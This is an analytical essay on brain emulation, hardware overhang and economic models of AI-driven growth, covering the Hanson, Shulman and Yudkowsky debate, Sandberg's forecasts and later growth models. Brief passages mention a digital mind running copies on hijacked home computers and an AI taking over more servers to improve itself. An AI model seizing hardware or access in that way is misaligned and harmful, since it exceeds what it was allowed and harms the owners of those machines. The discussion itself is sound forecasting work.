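A team must test whether each shortcut leaves the emulation sane. Some of this testing can speed up along with the engineers. A test copy running at 1,000 times human speed lives through a year in under nine hours. But if a test needs a month of calendar time, perhaps because the team has to build new hardware or compare the copy with a living person, engineers at that speed will wait decades of their own time for the result.

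Ord calls the time for one round of such a loop the generation time. He shows that if this time has a minimum above zero, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, because only a limited number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

In the example with p at 2 and 10,000 emulations, the continuous equation makes efficiency infinite after 12 months. If the team can install its improvements only once a month, efficiency is instead 47 times its starting value after 12 months and about 3,000 times after 15. The delay removes the infinity but postpones a thousandfold gain by only a few months, so it would reassure few people worried about the original result.

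A delay matters more to a project with a lot of hardware. With a million emulations and p = 2, the continuous equation reaches infinity in less than four days, but a team that needs a month for each round would still be using its original software on day 30. More computers could then make each round more productive but not shorter.

Ord thinks it quite plausible that each round of improvement will eventually add a fixed percentage. Growth would then speed up while the rounds got shorter, become steady once they reached their minimum length, and level off as the improvements ran out. For emulations, this path would include both the burst Shulman predicted and the steady growth Hanson predicted.

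### Can engineers make a mind cheaper without understanding it?

Yudkowsky objected to a step that Hanson and Shulman both accepted. He could believe that engineers might emulate a whole bird without understanding it, but he thought it a much stronger claim that they could then make the emulation several orders of magnitude more efficient without learning how the bird worked. If they understood a human mind well enough to run it a thousand times more efficiently without driving it insane, he argued, they could also improve it. The result would be much smarter than a copied person, and Hanson's economics of ordinary human workers would no longer apply.

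Hanson replied that the savings he had in mind were relative to a first emulation that would probably contain far too much detail. This is a good but limited answer. Since nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs, a cautious first team would include anything that might matter. It could then remove one kind of detail at a time and check whether the emulation still behaved normally. This would require good tests but no theory of how people think.

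But the team can remove only so much unnecessary detail. Once it reaches the simplest model of cells that still works, any further large reduction in computation would have to come from replacing whole circuits with something simpler that does the same job, and the engineers would need to know what that job is. In Shulman's equation, e would rise steeply at first and then flatten out, unless the researchers had by then learned enough about the mind to make such replacements.

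Emulated researchers would have unusually good conditions for learning exactly how human minds work. Shulman noted in the comments that they could experiment on working emulations. They could copy one, change a single circuit and compare the two. Hanson later compared this to learning to program by reading someone else's tangled machine code, and doubted that it would even double the speed of progress towards designed AI. Neither of them had much evidence. Neuroscientists have never been able to repeat an experiment on the same brain from exactly the same starting state, so their slow progress may be a poor guide to how fast emulated researchers would learn.

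Yudkowsky had first meant to reply that emulations were not an intelligence explosion, since they were "just people in silicon instead of carbon". He changed his mind because of Hanson's thousandfold savings. If those savings come only from removing unnecessary detail, his original reply is closer to the truth, though the economy could still change very quickly.

### Would the first team stay ahead?

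Hanson immediately replied that Shulman had made "a basic economic confusion". A team that sells emulations for more than they cost gets rich, but wealth doesn't by itself make anyone better at finding new ways to get richer, and other people with money can pay for research too.

Yudkowsky answered that the team with the cheapest emulations could do the cheapest research, and so would find the next savings first. Hanson told him to review opportunity cost, the value of what you give up by using something one way instead of another. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $40,000 a year to run, and other firms would pay $150,000 for its work. If the team keeps the engineer for its own research, it gives up that $150,000, so the work costs the team as much as it would cost any other firm. Hanson added that if buying from yourself at cost were a big advantage, firms would join large groups to trade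 with each other at cost, but conglomerates usually do better when broken up.

The argument is correct if the team can rent out every copy it can run. But Hanson writes in his post that regulators and customers might take months or years to accept emulations. Until they do, a team with spare computers gives up very little by using its copies for research. Shulman thought that emulations could earn money straight away by making music, games and books to sell online. That income would pay for more hardware, but it would also raise the opportunity cost of research, which partly supports Hanson's argument.

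Shulman argued, more convincingly, that the market price of an engineer isn't the only thing that matters. While only one team knows how to make an affordable emulation, that team gets far more research per dollar than anyone else. Renting out emulations could leak the design and end that advantage, so even a team that cared only about profit might prefer to keep improving the software first. Yudkowsky noted that many software companies already keep their source code private and sell only products or services.

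The economist James Miller defended Hanson's side on this point. He argued that a rival with a worse design could borrow all the money it needed, as long as investors expected it to eventually profit. Shulman agreed only if lenders could count on the courts to enforce repayment afterwards. A simpler problem with Miller's argument is that loans provide only money. A rival that is a year behind also lacks knowledge, which in his own example takes a lot of time as well as capital to get.

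Leaks might supply that knowledge. Hanson thought that humans got so far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees couldn't copy human ideas, whereas early farmers and industrialists had smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. He also mentioned Doug Engelbart, a computing pioneer who correctly saw that a team could use computer tools to build better ones, but whose team didn't come to dominate the industry. Shulman replied that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. This is consistent with Hanson's claim, which was only that human projects leak far more than humans did to chimpanzees.

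Both can be right about secrecy and still disagree about the outcome, because the effect of a few months' lead depends on how fast the software improves. With p at 1/2 and a million emulations, a one-year lead gives a 51-fold gain in efficiency if progress rises in proportion to the number of researchers, but only a 2.2-fold gain if it rises with the square root of that number. A competitor might survive for a while with costs twice as high as the leader's, especially if it had better salespeople or cheaper electricity, but not with costs 51 times as high. Engelbart's example is closer to the square-root case, since his tools made his colleagues more productive but didn't give him thousands of new ones.

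### When the hardware grows too

Hanson's new steady growth rate was for a whole economy over several years, in which factories would keep adding computers. Shulman's equation gives steady doubling only when p = 1, but that result assumes fixed hardware, so it does not necessarily conflict with Hanson's.

If h grows at a steady rate and p is below 1, growth in efficiency also settles at a steady rate:

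growth of e = p / (1 − p) × growth of h

When p is 1/2, efficiency eventually grows as fast as hardware. If the stock of computers doubles every year, the number of emulations each computer can run also doubles, so the number of emulated researchers quadruples. When p is 0.8, efficiency grows four times as fast as hardware. If p is 1/2 but progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, efficiency grows a third as fast as hardware. In each case, if factories stopped adding computers, growth in efficiency would gradually slow towards zero.

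Hanson's steady growth is therefore possible across a range of returns to research, as long as they are too low to produce runaway software growth on fixed hardware. Hardware growth then sets the long-run pace, and software improvement multiplies it. If efficiency has an upper limit, growth eventually falls to the pace of hardware alone. Shulman's burst would come earlier, when a project that has had a few thousand researchers can suddenly run as many emulated ones as the available computers will hold.

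## How much spare hardware exists when emulations arrive

How many emulated researchers the first successful project could run depends on how long suitable computers have been on sale. The brain scan, the cell models and the computing power are unlikely to be ready in the same year. If computing power comes last, there is no hardware overhang, and growth is limited by the price and supply of machines. If the cell models come last, computers get cheaper during the wait, and the project can start many copies at once.

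### What a ten-year wait adds

Suppose a project has a fixed budget. Let H be the year when that budget first covers the hardware for one emulation, and T the year when somebody first gets an emulation to work. If hardware per dollar doubles every two years, then in year T the budget buys:

number of copies = 2^((T − H)/2)

If hardware comes last, T equals H and a project with $500 million can run one emulation. If the cell models take another ten years, the same budget can run 32 emulations at about $16 million each. If they take another twenty years, it can run 1,024.

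The wait lets the project start with more copies, but it doesn't by itself make their number grow faster afterwards. With or without the wait, falling prices let the project double its workforce every two years. The overhang speeds up growth mainly if the copies do research, because 32 times as many researchers could improve the emulation software much sooner.

A two-year doubling is about right for arithmetic, but an emulation also has to fit in memory. If memory per dollar rises by only 9 per cent a year, as it has for NVIDIA's data-centre chips, the ten-year wait multiplies the number of copies by 2.4 instead of 32.

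The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, which compounds to 36-fold in three years, so a lot of hardware can build up during a short delay before emulations arrive. But most of it is in use, and the owners of emulations would have to outbid the current users.

Emulations might also steal hardware. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, estimated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked home computers. That assumes computers a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012 and a mind that needs only 10^13 operations a second. An emulation could easily need 10^18, in which case the same network would supply only about an eighth of what one copy needs.

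If scanning were the last required technology to mature, there would be plenty of hardware but few people to copy. Thousands of emulations might be copies of the same handful of people. Hanson's prediction of very low wages requires many scanned people competing for each kind of job, so wages could stay well above the cost of hardware until more scans were available.

### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

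The same reasoning led Shulman and Sandberg to expect a gradual takeoff if AI came early and a sharp one if it came late. In his summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg argued that an AI's effective intelligence rises in proportion to its hardware, since more hardware can make it faster, more capable or more numerous. Spare hardware would therefore make a takeoff both bigger and faster. Sandberg concluded that it is "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity".

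He thought a late, sharp takeoff would be the more dangerous kind. After decades of disappointment few governments would be prepared, and the leading team would be tempted to neglect safety to stay ahead. He suggested, among other things, working harder on scanning and neuroscience while hardware was still expensive, so that a takeoff based on brain emulation would come first. But he recognized that the neuroscience might stall and that hardware overhang applies to emulations too. An emulation-based takeoff would therefore be gradual only if the cell models were ready before the hardware to run them.

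The claim about late takeoffs depends on hardware continuing to improve during the wait. If progress stopped four years after a project could first afford one emulation, the overhang would stay at four copies, whether the cell models took another ten years or another hundred. If hardware improved slowly from the start, it could be the last requirement to arrive, and the takeoff would be late and smooth. Sandberg's version of the argument rules this out by assuming cheap human-level computers by about 2040. That assumption is reasonable for designed AI, which can use any method that works, but riskier for emulations, because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail they must reproduce.

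High running costs could also make a late takeoff more gradual. In the example above, the project can run 32 copies after ten years, but at $16 million each, no law firm would employ one as a lawyer. At the same rate of progress, the price would take about another 15 years to fall to $100,000. A laboratory could therefore have enough spare hardware to speed up its own research long before emulations affected the labour market. Only large software savings would bring the price down much sooner.

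Slow adoption is a weaker objection. When a questioner at his 2012 talk worried that rapid growth might tear society apart, Hanson answered that people's ability to adapt is one of the limits on growth, so he would predict slower growth if firms and governments couldn't keep up. This is plausible for the whole economy, where customers, courts and regulators take time to accept a new kind of worker. But slow adoption would delay a laboratory much less if it kept its copies for its own research.

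### Computing power at each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the hardware a human emulation would need at different levels of detail. Most participants at their workshop expected levels 4 to 6 to be necessary. The table shows the years when $1 million would first buy enough memory, or enough processing power to run the emulation at human speed. The two processing columns extend different trends, one for supercomputers and one for ordinary computers.

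| Level and what the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Memory for $1 million | Processing, supercomputer trend | Processing, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4. Firing of single neurons | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5. Voltages and currents in each part of a cell | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 |
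| 6. Concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7. Concentrations of proteins | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2034 | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2038 | 2052 | 2100 |
| 9. Positions of complexes in the cell | 10^9 | 10^30 | 2043 | 2063 | 2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2069 | 2111 | 2201 |

Each processing figure is the number of parts times the operations needed to update one part times the updates per second. At level 4, the roadmap's own inputs (10^15 connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second) give 10^19 rather than 10^18. A project with $1 billion could afford the memory about 14 years earlier than the table shows, and the processing 11 or 19 years earlier, depending on the trend.

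The choice of trend changes the estimated dates a great deal, and the slower one has been more accurate so far. A billion dollars should have bought 10^18 operations a second in 2008 on the supercomputer trend, or in 2023 on the slower, ordinary trend. The American supercomputer El Capitan reached 1.74 × 10^18 in 2024, and machines of its class typically cost about $600 million. Sotala's estimate that the hardware for an emulation might cost $1 million between 2019 and 2044 used only the faster trend.

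AI chips reduce the hardware cost of emulation if brain models can use the chips' low-precision arithmetic. At the server price in Binder's calculation, hardware that performs 10^18 such operations a second now costs about $14 million, still far more than the $1 million that the supercomputer trend predicted for 2019.

The memory forecast was much too optimistic. According to the roadmap, $1 billion should have bought 8,000 terabytes of memory in about 2005, but El Capitan has only about 5,400. Its memory is unusually fast and expensive, which explains part of the difference.

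On the slower trend, a billion-dollar project couldn't afford a level 5 emulation until about 2049, or a level 6 emulation until about 2068. Hardware could then easily be the last requirement met. But the level 5 figure assumes about 10,000 compartments per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses five in the more detailed of its two examples, and estimates that a cluster about the size of xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 AI chips, could run a human brain at that level. Nobody has shown whether five are enough, so emulating a human brain might take a computer that already exists or one that is decades away.

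### Sandberg's 100,000 scenarios

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg combined these uncertainties by drawing a random value for each, calculating when an emulation would first be possible, and repeating this 100,000 times.

Each run uses a level of detail, usually near level 5, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and calculates the year when that budget buys enough processing power. To project future prices, Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves to random samples of historical data, so that progress eventually levels off. In the model, serious work on scanning and cell models begins within the next 30 years. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten, while the time for neuroscience has a spread of 30 years. The emulation arrives once the computing power, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

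He repeated the exercise with a second set of historical prices, and then with prices that fall at a steady rate forever.

| | First data set, S-curve | Second data set, S-curve | Steady price decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if it ever happens | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | Nearly always |
| Cell models last | 35% | 51% | Rarely |
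| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Rarely |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | Never |

Changing the price data alone makes neuroscience the most common obstacle instead of hardware. Sandberg acknowledged that the results depend heavily on such choices and on his own guesses, particularly about neuroscience, where he knew of no good way to estimate progress.

The third column shows a late but smooth takeoff, the kind he had found hard to defend four years earlier. When its growth is fitted to the long-run trend, hardware improves so slowly that it is almost always the last technology to be ready, and there are few spare computers when the first emulation works. Even in the first version, hardware-limited arrivals tend to come later than the others. This is partly because research on scanning and neuroscience begins within 30 years in the model, but it shows that emulations can arrive late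 without a large hardware overhang.

Sandberg measured the hardware overhang as the number of emulations that $1 million would buy when they first arrive, because he thought emulations would start competing with human workers at about that price. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the number is at most one and may be as low as a thousandth. If another requirement is met last, the number can be enormous. The densest half of his results lies below a thousand copies, but the top quarter starts at several billion and the top tenth at 10^16.

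The upper figures in Sandberg's forecast aren't credible. His 90 per cent range for computing power in 2100 reaches 3 × 10^52 operations a second per dollar. He cites an estimate that a computer storing one bit per atom could do at most about 10^40 operations a second per kilogram. One dollar would therefore have to buy about three billion tonnes of computer running at that limit. Sandberg was unsure how much weight the extreme cases deserved.

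The model leaves out the costs of electricity and memory, which make hardware a tighter limit. In most of the scenarios, an emulation uses far more power than a brain, and in some it uses more than the world generates. Sandberg ignored memory because he expected it to be cheap enough many years before processing was. For large brains the opposite now seems true. Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory capacity and the links between chips limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing speed does.

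If hardware were the last thing needed, people would probably have plenty of warning. By the roadmap's estimates, a mouse emulation needs about a thousandth of the computing power of a human one at the same level of detail, so it should become affordable 11 to 19 years earlier. If neuroscience were the last thing needed, a breakthrough could follow a long period of little apparent progress.

### Worms, flies, fish and mice

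The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers published a map of its wiring in 1986. A single computer chip of that decade could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Yet nobody has convincingly emulated the worm. At one doubling every two years, computing power per dollar has grown about a millionfold since the map appeared, so the hardware overhang for emulating the worm is already enormous.

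A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but researchers still lack full data on how strongly neurons affect each other and how each one responds. To set those values, they need recordings of living neurons, and the best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes while it is held still. Recordings alone may not be enough, because many different sets of values can reproduce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want experiments that switch individual neurons on or off and measure how the others respond.

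Brain emulation has gone furthest in the fruit fly. Researchers have complete wiring maps of an adult female's brain and of a male's brain and nerve cord. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used the female map to model all of the brain's neurons, about 140,000. When they fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons, the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. But most of the simulated neurons stayed inactive, and the model can't fly, court or learn. Schons says a gaming computer can run a brain of this size, so the model isn't short of computing power.

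Microscopes can record activity in about 80 per cent of a larval zebrafish's brain at once, though usually too slowly to detect individual spikes. By September 2025, several teams had imaged whole fish brains in enough detail to see synapses, but were still correcting the computer's tracing of the neurons. A benchmark called ZAPBench measures how well models predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 fish neurons from the preceding ten seconds. The test is useful, but it falls far short of showing that a model would behave like a particular fish.

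The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and people have fully checked only about 2 per cent of the neurons in that map. The largest human map covers about a millionth of the brain. Researchers can record the activity of about a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons.

Scanning is improving quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain could take 17 years, and that checking the tracing alone could cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million might be enough. Chemists can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size so that cheaper light microscopes can image it, coloured protein labels help tell neurons apart, and Google's PATHFINDER software does much of the checking. If these methods work together on a whole brain, the cost will have fallen at least 70-fold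 in a few years, much faster than the price of computers.

Recording neural activity is much harder to scale up. Technicians can spend years imaging a dead brain, but a living brain is opaque and moves, and electrodes damage it. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect anyone to record every neuron in a mammal's brain in the foreseeable future. They plan to learn from small animals how a neuron's shape and chemistry determine what it does, and then work out the behaviour of human neurons from a scan. Whether that will work is the largest open question in the field. They estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

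### Affordable for a laboratory but not for an employer

Today's hardware may already be nearly good enough for a simple model of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron and its connections need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, 86 billion of them need 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes. That would fill about 5,000 to 10,000 of the newest AI chips, which would cost roughly $250 million to $500 million at Binder's server prices. This is within the range Sandberg allowed for a project's computing budget.

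A computer with enough memory to hold a brain may still be too slow to run it at human speed. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 AI chips, but the simulation ran 120 times slower than a brain. The team also used far fewer synapses than a real brain has, and guessed most of the wiring from a coarse scan. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it could cut the arithmetic by several orders of magnitude. It would save much less memory, because the computer has to store every synapse, active or not.

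This emulation would also be nearly useless to an employer, because both of the report's example models leave out the long-term changes in synapses that let a brain form new memories. Adding those changes would take more computer memory, and researchers don't yet know the rules that govern them.

Electricity would also cost $5 million to $10 million a year, more than any ordinary job would justify, assuming each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

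Schons guesses that a convincing mouse model might cost about $1 billion in the 2030s, and that the first human model might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. The human date could be wrong by decades. The table shows how large an overhang would build up by 2048, starting from today's hardware cost of $250 million to $500 million.

| | Price halves every two years | Memory per dollar rises 9% a year |
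|---|---|---|
| Hardware for one emulation in 2048 | $120,000–$240,000 | $38 million–$75 million |
| Copies that $1 billion would buy | About 4,000–8,000 | About 13–27 |
| Year when one copy costs $1 million | 2042–2044 | 2090–2098 |

In the first column, emulations would be cheap enough to compete with well-paid people almost as soon as they worked, and many could start at once. In the second, a laboratory could run a small team, but wider use would have to wait for cheaper memory or much more efficient software. The truth is probably in between, because machines designed for emulations could offer more memory per dollar than AI chips do.

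The first human emulation therefore doesn't look hardware-limited at the moment. Cell models are the furthest behind and, judging by the worm, could stay behind long after computers are powerful enough. Hardware could still be the last requirement met if an emulation needs thousands of compartments per neuron, or has to track the chemistry inside each one. If AI greatly speeds up neuroscience, the wait for cell models and the overhang would both shrink, though the experiments would still take time.

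Hardware could still limit how fast the number of emulations grows after the first ones arrive. Until a copy costs less than the worker it replaces, the number of working emulations would depend mostly on how quickly memory and electricity got cheaper, and on how much engineers could cut the computation each emulation needs without harming the emulated mind.

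## What later models of AI growth took from the emulation economy

Nobody has emulated a human brain, but economists and AI researchers have kept building models in which machines replace workers and investors can buy more machines. Most of these models use trained AI systems or unspecified robots instead of emulations. Some papers cite Hanson. Others use similar equations without mentioning him, but the similarity is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who adds machine labour to a standard growth model will get a model like his.

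### Yudkowsky's distinction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) classed Hanson's growth model as an economic speedup, not an intelligence explosion. In Hanson's equations, computers can do the work of skilled people, so output doubles much faster, but no worker is ever smarter than a person. The equations therefore can't show what would happen if smarter minds designed still smarter ones, the process that the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion in 1965.

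Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to explain what would decide between the two outcomes. The reactor's behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. Fermi ran the reactor at 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, and without them k would have been below 1. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

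For AI, the equivalent of k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If k is below 1, even millions of copies of a genius achieve little more than one. If it is slightly above 1, AI does a growing share of the world's work and economic growth gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson. If k is far above 1, an AI can rewrite its own software or take over more servers, and so improve "without the need to build new chip factories first".

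This combines the question of whether the minds get smarter with the question of whether growth has to wait for factories, and the two can have different answers. The emulated researchers in Shulman's 2008 argument could multiply explosively on existing hardware without any of them being smarter than a human. Conversely, minds much smarter than ours might still have to wait for new chip plants.

### Hanson's model in an economics survey

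The clearest case of direct influence is in a survey by two economists. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, include a simple model "inspired by Hanson (2001)":

Y = Q^a × L^b × W^(1−a−b)

Y is output, Q is equipment, L is labour and W is land, which is fixed. Firms can use any piece of capital either as equipment or as a robot that does human work. At first a robot costs more than a person, so firms build only equipment. All capital becomes more productive at a steady rate, and eventually robots are worth building. If that rate is g_A, then:

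growth before robots = g_A × a / (1 − a)

growth with robots = g_A × (a + b) / (1 − a − b)

Trammell and Korinek kept Hanson's perfect substitute for human labour, robots that are at first too expensive to use. They note, following a suggestion by Yudkowsky, that these robots could be emulations. But they dropped Hanson's separate term for computers, which greatly lowers the predicted growth. With Hanson's exponents of 0.5 for equipment and 0.25 for labour, growth in their model triples when robots arrive. An economy growing at 4.3 per cent a year would reach about 13 per cent, compared with 45 per cent in Hanson's model.

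The gap arises because all equipment in the simpler model improves at the same rate, so the economy benefits from most of that improvement before robots arrive. In Hanson's model, fast-improving computers matter little until they can replace workers.

Wages depend on whether robots improve as fast as other equipment. If they do, wages eventually fall towards zero. If only the other equipment improves, growth doubles instead of tripling, and wages stay level.

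The survey also covers a model by the economists Mookherjee and Ray that drops Hanson's assumption that firms can turn output directly into workers. In their model, making robots takes labour too, and robots may be worse at it than people. If robots can produce more robot labour than they use up in the process, growth can continue without people. Otherwise people have to keep doing part of the work, and output eventually reaches a ceiling. Copying an emulation takes almost no labour, but building the computer to run it takes some, so the condition applies to emulations as well.

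### Davidson's feedback loop

Davidson (2021) asked in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* whether AI could raise world growth above 30 per cent a year. He based his answer on a theory of long-run history in which, for thousands of years, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Growth sped up until about 1880, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI workers would restore the loop, because an economy with more output could build more of them.

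In Davidson's model, as in Hanson's, investment can increase the supply of labour. The main change is that the new workers also improve technology, which Hanson allowed only in his learning-by-doing version. Growth then keeps accelerating instead of settling at a higher steady rate. Davidson thought growth above 30 per cent by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. His argument rests mainly on theories of ideas and population, so it is less closely linked to emulations than the survey is, though he thanks Shulman for reviewing drafts in depth.

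Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, discuss Hanson's 2001 paper and give a condition for this kind of acceleration. Growth accelerates if the exponents of everything that investment can increase, plus a number for how strongly technology responds to research, add up to more than 1. They put that number at 0.32 from American data. Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so the total is 1.09, and by this test growth in his economy would accelerate too.

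### What a machine worker may cost

Erdil and Besiroglu also calculated how fast an economy could grow if neither technology nor hardware prices ever improved. They used the equation Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, in which K is capital and L includes both people and AI workers. Investors divide their money between capital and new AI workers. Growth then exceeds 30 per cent a year if:

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

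Here c is the cost of building one AI worker, and s is the share of output the economy saves. The price of AI chips and an estimate that a brain does 10^15 operations a second put c at about $15,000. The economy would then have to save 20 per cent of its output, which many countries have done. But if the brain does 10^16 operations a second, c rises to $150,000, and growth of 30 per cent would require people to save everything they produce.

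Cheaper hardware has since made the condition easier to meet. Binder's server costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers, which is about $3,300 per worker, so a saving rate of 7 per cent would be enough. That cost excludes robots, and the formula does not account for wear. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that if machines lost 30 per cent of their value each year, the required saving rate would double.

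As in Binder's model, growth can be this fast without cheaper hardware because nothing is in fixed supply. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about a 50% chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. Their main doubts were about regulation, scarce inputs such as energy, and how quickly automation would happen.

### Computing power that makes AI more capable

In Hanson's economy, more hardware adds workers but never makes them more capable. In a second report, published in 2023, on how fast takeoff might be, Davidson instead modelled AI as able to do more kinds of work when it is trained on more computing power. He measured takeoff from when AI could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them, and his central estimate was about three years.

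Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, built a model of the whole economy in which training works in a similar way. Its central step is to convert computing power into workers. For each task that AI can do:

machine workers = computing power used on the task / computing power one worker needs

This is the same arithmetic that gives the number of emulations running at human speed. The model adds machine workers to human ones, as Hanson did, and combines labour on all the different tasks into a total, T. Output is then:

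Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

K is other capital, F is an input in fixed supply, such as land, and α and μ are their exponents. The economy invests part of its output in chips and research. This investment increases computing power, which provides more workers and increases the number of tasks AI can do.

GATE doesn't cite Hanson's paper, but it does cite Davidson's 2023 report and a review in which Erdil and Besiroglu described Hanson's model two years earlier. At least two of GATE's creators therefore knew Hanson's work, though they don't say they built on it.

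Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that economic growth in the default version of their model can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. For growth above 30 per cent, AI must be able to do about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. In a more cautious version, displaced workers can't change jobs, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and developers don't capture all the benefits of their research. Growth in that version is still 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks.

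The dates are much less believable. In the default version, growth is 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. World investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project. They suggest that investors may be spending too little, but such a large gap may also mean that the model leaves out something investors know.

Fast growth at 30 per cent automation would also be temporary. With the model's default settings, unlimited machine labour on 30 per cent of tasks can raise T to at most about 2.5 times its original level. To keep growing at 20 per cent a year, the economy would have to keep automating new tasks.

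The announcement of Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) acknowledges that the model treats AI without a body as a perfect substitute for people in every task, although many jobs would need robots. A LessWrong post, *On not feeling the AGI*, objects that the model effectively has only one consumer product. In reality, AI might make software almost free while haircuts stayed expensive. People would then spend a larger share of their money on haircuts, and further progress in software would add little to growth.

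### Output that grows with computing power

Hardware sets the pace most directly in Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo assumes that AI can eventually do any human job if it has enough computing power. He divides work into bottlenecks, which growth can't continue without, and supplementary work, which people could keep doing without holding growth back. He proves that firms will eventually use AI for every bottleneck. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

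Y = A × (Q + h)

Q is the economy's total computing power, and h is the amount that would be needed to replace every human worker. A is a constant. As Q grows, h becomes negligible, so output grows at the same rate as computing power. If AI also does scientific research, growth is faster:

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The American estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu used implies a 1/β of about 0.32, so output would grow about a third faster than computing power.

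Restrepo's wage rule is close to Hanson's, since people earn what the computing power needed to replace them would earn. But wages level off in Restrepo's economy and halve every two years in Hanson's. Restrepo's model has no land or separate stock of factories that could become scarce as machine workers multiply. He proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, but accepts that the proof fails if they have to compete with AI for other scarce resources.

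Restrepo also concludes that automated research need not cause runaway growth, because runaway growth would require an exploding amount of computing power. He reaches this conclusion largely because he takes the growth of computing power as given. In GATE, the economy buys computers with its output. If Restrepo's economy did the same, better technology would make each computer more productive, the extra output would buy more computers, and growth would accelerate.

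It would also be wrong to put today's growth in AI chips straight into Restrepo's formula. For physical work, he counts energy as well as computing power in Q, and assumes that AI has whatever machines it needs. Output could then grow only as fast as people or robots could build the computing power, energy supply and machines together.

Restrepo's account of the transition resembles the older argument about hardware and insight. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and each group's pay changes smoothly. If firms are instead waiting for the right algorithm, they adopt it as soon as it exists, and workers who lose their last remaining task take a sudden pay cut. Restrepo doesn't cite Hanson or that debate, though he cites Trammell and Korinek's survey and uses Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap for the brain's computing power. He says he built on economists' existing models of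 automation, which are enough to explain the resemblance.

### Why a few human tasks could hold growth back

Suppose approving a loan takes ten steps of one hour each, and an office has ten workers, so it approves one loan an hour. Computers then take over nine of the steps and do them instantly and for free. If all ten workers can do the last step, the office approves ten loans an hour, and adding more computers won't raise that. If only one of them can do it, the office still approves one loan an hour.

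Most of the economy is less rigid than this, because people can often make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they can do so. It is zero in the loan office but one in Hanson's equation, so in his model plentiful machine labour can always make up for scarce human labour. This is why reserving some jobs for humans lowered growth there only from 45 to 31 per cent a year.

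If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the tasks left to people cap output. The table uses a formula from Erdil and Besiroglu to show how many times larger output could become if machine labour were unlimited and people moved freely to the remaining tasks.

| Tasks left to people | Elasticity 0 (the loan office) | Elasticity 0.33 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.61 (GATE's default) |
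|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 5.8 |
| A tenth | 10 | 32 | 100 | 345 |
| A hundredth | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | About 120,000 |

If it took 20 years to automate half of all tasks, even unlimited machine labour would add only about 3.5 to 9 percentage points to annual growth. Automating nine tenths in the same time would add 12 to 34 points. Most of the gain therefore comes late in the process, and its effect on the growth rate depends on how quickly the last tasks are automated.

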